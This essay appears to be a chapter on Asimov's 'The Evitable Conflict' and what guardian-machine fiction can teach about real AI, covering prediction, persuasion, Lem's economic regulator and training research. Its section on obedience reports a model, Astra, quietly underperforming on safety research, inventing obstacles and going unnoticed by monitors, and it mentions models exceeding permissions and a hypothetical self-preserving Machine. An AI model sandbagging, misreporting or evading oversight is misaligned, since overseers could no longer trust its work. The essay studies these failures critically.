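Sparing people's feelings is also a weaker reason for secrecy than it sounds. A husband who hides an affair may be right that the truth would hurt his wife, but it would hurt because he has done something she has good reason to resent, whether or not she finds out. Byerley's reaction to Calvin's theory is similar. He says that mankind has lost its say, not that his pride is hurt, and the loss would be just as real if she had never told him.

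### The case for the Machines

The Machines have given people a great deal in return. Byerley says that unemployment and shortages have ended, that famine is known only from history books, and that the new economy puts an end to war. Szegeczowska does not mind depending on the North if it means peace after seven thousand years of fighting. Ching Hso-lin's great-grandfather died in the Japanese invasion of China and his grandfather lived through the civil war that followed, and Asimov remarks that nobody but their children knew or cared. Ching himself helps look after 1.7 billion people who have enough to eat.

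The losses Calvin lists are a plant, an engineer's career, a mercury mine and some influence at a steel company. The Second World War killed at least fifty million people, so if the Machines prevented even one war like it, a philosopher would need to value freedom very highly to want them gone. Sparrow says the benefits of a friendly superintelligence would have to be "spectacular indeed" to justify giving up our freedom. Few benefits would be more spectacular than an end to war and famine, so the Machines might pass even his test.

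These benefits are a better defence of the Machines' planning than of their secret campaign against the Society for Humanity. People knew about the planning and chose to follow it because it worked. The campaign was necessary only if the Society could have destroyed the Machines. Byerley thought it might, but Ngoma called its members "crackpots, but harmless". If Ngoma was right, the world could have had peace without Vrasayana losing his plant.

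Goertzel defends his AI Nanny by comparing it to government, which he considers odious but necessary. Most people put up with taxes and police because they expect life without them to be worse. But republicans accept a government's power only if citizens can challenge its decisions and, ultimately, overthrow it. The Nanny could not do the job Goertzel wants it for unless it could defeat anyone who tried to overthrow it before its term ended.

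## Where do the stories mislead about real machines?

Stephen Byerley and Susan Calvin disagree about whether people should welcome rule by well-meaning machines. Neither has to find out whether the Machines mean well, because Asimov has decided that they do. A story can't give evidence for what its author stipulates. The stories about guardian machines share several stipulations: the machines have good motives, predict people almost perfectly, keep to the letter of their rules and act with a single will, and sooner or later a character works out what they are doing.

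Readers can drop these assumptions one at a time and see which lessons still hold. Some writers, however, doubt that stories can teach much about AI.

### The case against learning from stories

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) points out that if people judge which futures are realistic partly by what they have watched and read, they will overestimate the chance of events that make a good story. He calls this the good-story bias. He asks readers when they last saw a film in which humanity suddenly went extinct, without warning and with nobody to take its place. Such an extinction may be much more likely than heroes defeating an army of robots, but it would be dull to watch. He advises people to give more credence to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones. He doesn't show that the bias exists, and he calls the research on how people estimate risks ambiguous.

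In "The Evitable Conflict", Hiram Mackenzie suggests that the Machines make mistakes because nobody has given them the right data. This dull explanation would have made a poor ending, so a reader who accepts Bostrom's advice should take it more seriously than Asimov's plot encourages. But the bias toward good stories can also make steering seem less dangerous than it is. If nobody ever noticed the machines' steering, there would be no plot, so readers meet only the cases that somebody discovers and may come to think that such steering is usually discovered.

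When Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people responded more than half the time by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) argues that even the most careful science fiction is not a forecast, because a forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes and a novelist has to choose one. He parodies a novel that tries to do both, in which the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%.

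Readers then remember all the author's choices as a single scenario and ask whether it will come true. If each of the five stipulations independently had an even chance of holding for a real machine, all five would hold only one time in 32.

Yudkowsky also thinks people treat films as if they were the history of another planet. He once caught himself doing this after someone cited a character by the novelist Vernor Vinge as evidence that linking brains to computers would not make people much more intelligent. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about what had happened to a man who never existed. Anyone who says that a computer could run the world's economy because Asimov's Machines did is making the same mistake.

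### Fiction as a thought experiment

The philosopher Catherine Elgin defends fiction as a way of understanding the world. Her *Understanding* (1993) describes thought experiments as scientific fictions, and literary fictions as aesthetic thought experiments. *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details* (Borstner and Todorović, 2025) sets out the longer argument she published in 2014. To find out what causes something, a scientist isolates it and holds everything else constant. In a thought experiment, a philosopher does this in the imagination, by fixing a few conditions and working out what follows. Elgin thinks a novelist also selects and arranges circumstances so that a pattern stands out.

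The selection matters because, as Elgin argues in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, too much information hides patterns, and some real patterns show up only under simplifying assumptions. Physics students learn how things fall by first ignoring the air. Asimov's stipulation that the Machines mean well is useful in the same way. If the Machines hated people, readers would blame Vrasayana's ruin on the hatred. Because the Machines mean well, readers have to look for the cause in their power and the wording of the First Law.

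This is consistent with Yudkowsky's objection to using stories as forecasts. He has used Banks's Culture novels himself to ask what sort of future people would enjoy, and the answer doesn't depend on how likely the Culture is.

Borstner and Todorović reject Elgin's comparison because stories are full of emotional details that an experimenter would remove. They cite research in which people's moral judgements changed with the ethnicity of the person sacrificed, or became harsher when they could identify the victim. Even professional philosophers respond to how a case is worded. Borstner and Todorović accept that a philosopher can extract a bare thought experiment from a story, but would want to test it separately.

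Their objection applies well to the two classic stories. Williamson shows Aurora losing her cooking, her novels and her sweets, while in Asimov's story Vrasayana never appears and Ching describes the character's ruin in a few lines of conversation. This difference may partly explain why the humanoids seem worse than the Machines, although the brain surgery would also explain much of that feeling.

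Stokke (2025), in *Fiction as a defeater*, argues that when a statement comes from a work of fiction, this counts against believing it on the basis of that work alone. Calvin's word is therefore no reason to think that a Machine could correct for a disobedient manager. Arithmetic does provide a reason, independent of Asimov's story, because a Machine could ask for more from a manager who always delivers 80% of what it requests.

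A stipulation can also produce a moral verdict that doesn't carry over to real cases. Fisher's *In defence of fictional examples* discusses this objection using the ticking bomb, an imaginary case from which people conclude that torture is permissible in principle. Real torture is likely to be ineffective, and people no longer approve when they consider a realistic case. Calvin's approval of the Machines may similarly depend on Asimov's stipulation that they have ended war and famine.

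### Good motives

In "Robbie", the first story in *I, Robot*, George Weston assures his wife that their daughter's robot nursemaid "just can't help being faithful and loving and kind". He says the First Law makes it mathematically impossible for Robbie to harm anyone. In the last story, Byerley is equally sure that machines no human being can inspect have the good of humanity at heart, again because of the First Law.

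Calvin says the Machines' first care is to preserve themselves "for us". If nobody could rely on that law, all her evidence would also fit a Machine that wanted to preserve itself for its own sake. Such a Machine would keep the economy running well, because people would otherwise get rid of it. It would also quietly remove its critics and refuse to explain why. Byerley could watch it for decades without learning which kind of Machine he had.

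Machines that mean well and machines that don't would behave differently once people were better off without them. In Asimov's later story, the Machines phase themselves out, which is good evidence that they meant well. But this evidence comes only at the end, too late to help anyone decide whether to accept their rule.

A machine that lacks good motives need not be malicious. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem thought that myths about robot revolts came from imagining machines as people. *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* (Brown, 2026) describes Lem's *Golem XIV* (1973), in which the American military tries to instil values in a supercomputer, including the national interest and obedience to the president. Golem says it has no interest in American supremacy, and won't change its position even when its makers threaten to dismantle it. It doesn't want power, and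 the only trait it shares with people is curiosity.

When a machine's motives are in doubt, people need to find out what those motives are before asking whether they should accept good guidance from it, and preferably before they come to depend on it.

### Near-perfect prediction

Calvin says that a Machine can judge exactly how far a manager will disobey it. Earlier in the story, Mackenzie gives Byerley a reason to doubt this. The cotton industry employs buyers who pull a tuft from a bale, feel it, tease it apart, listen to it crackle and perhaps touch it with their tongues. They then assign the cotton to one of about a dozen classes. No textile chemist knows exactly what the buyers are testing, and the buyers can't explain it. The Machine can't replace them because nobody has the data it would need.

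The economist Friedrich Hayek had made a related argument against central planning in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). A planner would need facts scattered among millions of people, and many of those facts are useful only briefly and in one place. A shipper, for instance, earns his living by knowing which cargo boats are about to sail half empty. Such facts disappear when officials combine them into statistics. Hayek thought prices coordinated people's decisions better. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, without needing to know why it is scarce.

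Mackenzie's example is weaker than Hayek's today. Instruments now measure the length, strength and colour of cotton fibres. Engineers can also train an AI system on thousands of tufts labelled with the buyers' verdicts, so the buyers don't need to explain their judgments. Hayek's shipper is harder to replace, because a machine can't learn from a fact that nobody has recorded. The labour shortage in Mexico came from missing data of this kind.

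Researchers have also tested how well anyone can predict individual lives. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families when the child was fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams used data on 4,242 families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering each child from birth to age nine.

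Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions on a scale where zero is no better than guessing the average and one is perfect. The best models scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well.

Later results have been more mixed. Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed forty of the families and reported in 2024 that some of the models' errors came from events after the data ended or from things the survey had not measured. With richer records, Germans Savcisens and colleagues did better in a study of the Danish population. In a group of people aged 35 to 65, half of whom died within four years, their model correctly predicted whether a person would die about 78% of the time. In another 2024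 study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built an AI imitation of each person. The imitations matched people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

The Fragile Families result is therefore weaker evidence against the Machines than it may seem. To correct for a steel manager's disobedience, a Machine has to predict what he will do with its next instruction, and it can learn from how he responded to every earlier one. That is much easier than predicting a child's grades six years ahead. But Calvin also thinks the Machines are leading the world towards an ideal society over generations, which would require the harder, long-range kind of prediction.

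Susan Calvin's theory is also no longer reassuring if the Machines predict imperfectly. She says they never do more than minimal harm, but a Machine can guarantee this only if it knows how its plans will turn out. A Machine with worse predictions might still give Villafranca a false answer to get rid of him, and the cave-in might kill his workers.

### Influence without knowing anyone well

A machine may not need to predict individuals to influence a crowd. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested this on 76,977 people in Britain in "The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI" (*Science*, 2025). Each participant talked with one of nineteen AI models about one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100.

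The most persuasive version of the AI moved people by about 16 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by about 26. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than one point. Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Voters' views of candidates seem harder to change. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk with an AI before the 2024 presidential election. An AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points.

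Asimov's Machines say very little and adjust each instruction to one manager's habits, whereas the AI in Hackenburg's experiments argued at length, and knowing about the listener hardly made it more persuasive. Influence through argument is easier to study, because a researcher can read the conversations and check the facts. It also needs no detailed knowledge of anybody, so a much less capable machine than Asimov's could use it. The experiments can't show how much people would change their views outside a study, where they could end the conversation or hear opposing arguments.

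### Lem's regulator

Lem praised the central theme of "The Evitable Conflict" as valuable for thinking about the future. He had already worked out his own version in a non-fiction book, *Summa Technologiae* (1964), which imagines a "black box" that regulates a country's economy without understanding people. Nobody knows its algorithm, and it always acts on partial knowledge. It learns from its mistakes, some of which may make millions of people miserable.

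Lem supposes that the box predicts a fall in living standards because the population is growing too fast. It learns of a harmless chemical that makes women fertile on only a few days a year, and decides to put it in the drinking water. The plan has to be secret, because people who knew about it would drink from rivers and wells instead. To prevent such secret interventions, Lem's designers require the box to publish every change it intends to make, and they give a human advisory body the power to stop it.

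The advisers block the chemical. But most cases are less clear, and if the advisers veto too often, the box can't regulate anything. After a few vetoes, it looks for other ways to slow population growth, such as encouraging people to marry late or rewarding them for having few children. If those fail, it may find that birth rates fall where people take a certain medicine for tooth decay. The medicine causes a mutation that reduces fertility only when combined with a second mutation, caused by a remedy for baldness.

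The box tells the advisers about the link, as its rules require. They test the tooth medicine on animals, which don't take anything for baldness, and find it safe. The box then promotes the medicine, and the birth rate falls. The box has hidden nothing, because it knows nothing about genes and has found only a correlation. Lem says it is no "electronic Satan" and doesn't know what it is doing.

Lem's example has two advantages over Asimov's. The box doesn't need to predict people exactly, since it can keep trying things until the birth rate falls. Its secret also stays hidden without anyone having to hide it. A duty to give true reasons might have exposed Asimov's Machines, but it would get only a statistic from Lem's box.

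Lem's example also relies on stipulations, including two mutations that happen to combine in just the right way. He admits that it is crude, but points to thalidomide, the sedative that turned out to cause birth defects. He concludes that people should use such machines to study society and keep the decisions for themselves. The philosopher Robin Zebrowski has since argued, in *Artificial Instinct*, that recent failures in AI make this a good time to return to Lem's thinking.

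### Strict obedience to the letter

Writers use these stories to test the wording of rules, so the machines must follow the rules as written. Companies train today's AI models to follow rules, but the training doesn't always succeed.

Results can be uneven across models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model of that name, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it had permission to do. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while Astra did so 0% of the time.

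In November 2026, however, OpenAI reported in "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" that Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then tested it on matched coding tasks, and Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as research into making AI more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Astra's drop was associated with its ethical doubts, and the gap grew during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause.

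Astra had reason to object to many of these tasks. Some involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says that openly refusing would arguably have been right.

The resemblance to the Machines is fairly close. The troubles with steel and the canal looked like the ordinary mistakes of a system nobody expected to be perfect. Astra's poor work looked like ordinary failure too, since it failed most of the graded items under either description. If Calvin is right, the Machines also had moral reasons they didn't disclose.

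But Calvin credits the Machines with a plan for all of humanity, while OpenAI's finding is about the quality of work on particular tasks. Nothing suggests that Astra was trying to bring about a larger outcome through other people's decisions, so it was not steering them. The Machines also keep the First Law, at least as Calvin interprets it, whereas Astra failed to do honestly what people asked.

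OpenAI also gave the model matched tasks under two descriptions and counted the results. Byerley could not make such a comparison because he had no way to see how the canal project would have gone under an engineer who had never joined the Society.

If machines don't reliably obey, a perfectly worded rule protects people less than the stories suggest, and a rough rule that a machine nearly always keeps may protect them better. But real models can often tell what a rule is for. Williamson's humanoids take wooden blocks away from children because of the splinters. A current language model could easily explain that Sledge didn't intend this, though it might not act on that understanding.

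### A single will

Asimov's four Machines never disagree, and the humanoids share a single brain. In reality, several companies sell competing AI models, and a person who distrusts one can ask another.

A second Machine, built by somebody else, would have helped Villafranca. He could have asked it whether his figures for the canal allowed for heavy rain. Suppose that each of four Machines had an even chance of noticing a bad answer. If their chances were independent, all four would miss it only about 6% of the time. If they all missed the same errors, they would miss it 50% of the time, so asking three more would not help. Competing models that learn from much the same text may be closer to the second case.

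Several machines with different aims could also push people towards a result that none of them chose. A Machine for steel and a Machine for canals might each make sensible requests for workers and together empty a town. This would resemble a market more than steering, and Byerley could not blame the result on any one Machine.

### A character who works out the truth

Calvin explains the Machines, Sledge explains the humanoids, and the last pages of *The Player of Games* reveal a drone's disguise. Without such scenes, readers wouldn't know what the stories were about. Yudkowsky remarks that characters can be ignorant, but an author can't say "I don't know". Asimov comes closer to saying it than most authors, since nobody confirms Calvin's guess.

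In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", Stephen Byerley learns that the Machines are steering humanity because he consults Susan Calvin. Without her, he would have gone on blaming the Society for Humanity, and historians would have recorded the fall in mercury production as an ordinary slow year. Real people may have no one like Calvin to consult, so they should be careful about concluding that no machine is steering them just because nobody has detected one. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that a machine is steering people, and that investigators would have a one in ten chance of detecting it if it were. If they find nothing, the chance that a machine is steering people falls only to about 47%.

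But the same calculation doesn't support treating the lack of evidence as a sign of the machine's cleverness, because finding nothing still lowered the estimated probability of steering. The estimate would fall much further if investigators had a good chance of finding the steering, so better tests are more useful than another brilliant guess. With a 90% chance of discovery, finding nothing would lower the probability from 50% to about 9%.

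### Stories as material for machines

AI models learn from enormous amounts of text, including science fiction and discussions of it, so stories about machines may now affect how real ones behave. Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to make use of this in *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which draws on 824 films, television series, novels and other books. They had a language model recall moments when a fictional robot or AI made an important decision, then write questions about similar situations. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers, and people voted on a smaller set of them.

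The fictional machines' decisions matched the human votes only 21.2% of the time. Current models' decisions matched them 79.4% of the time with no special instructions, and 95.8% when Sermanet and colleagues gave the models written rules derived from the stories. With prompts designed to make the models misbehave, the rules raised agreement from 23.3% to 92.3%.

The 21.2% figure roughly measures Bostrom's good-story bias. Writers need machines that make bad decisions at important moments, so a reader who treated fictional machines as a sample of real ones would expect a bad decision about four times out of five. The models' high scores also call for some caution, because they measure which answers a model picks, not what it would do when given a task.

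Anthropic has tested whether stories can change a model's behaviour. In "Teaching Claude Why" (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models on several kinds of material and then tested them on fictional dilemmas in which a model might misbehave. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on one such test to about zero. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test, but it did no better in separate audits.

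These results suggest that a model can learn something general from a story that it may not learn by practising for the test. It is still uncertain how general this learning is. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

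Existing stories are not ideal for this purpose because so few are about machines that behave well and tell people what they are doing. In a suitable story, the Machine might warn Vrasayana that a better iodine plant was coming, and he would renovate in time.
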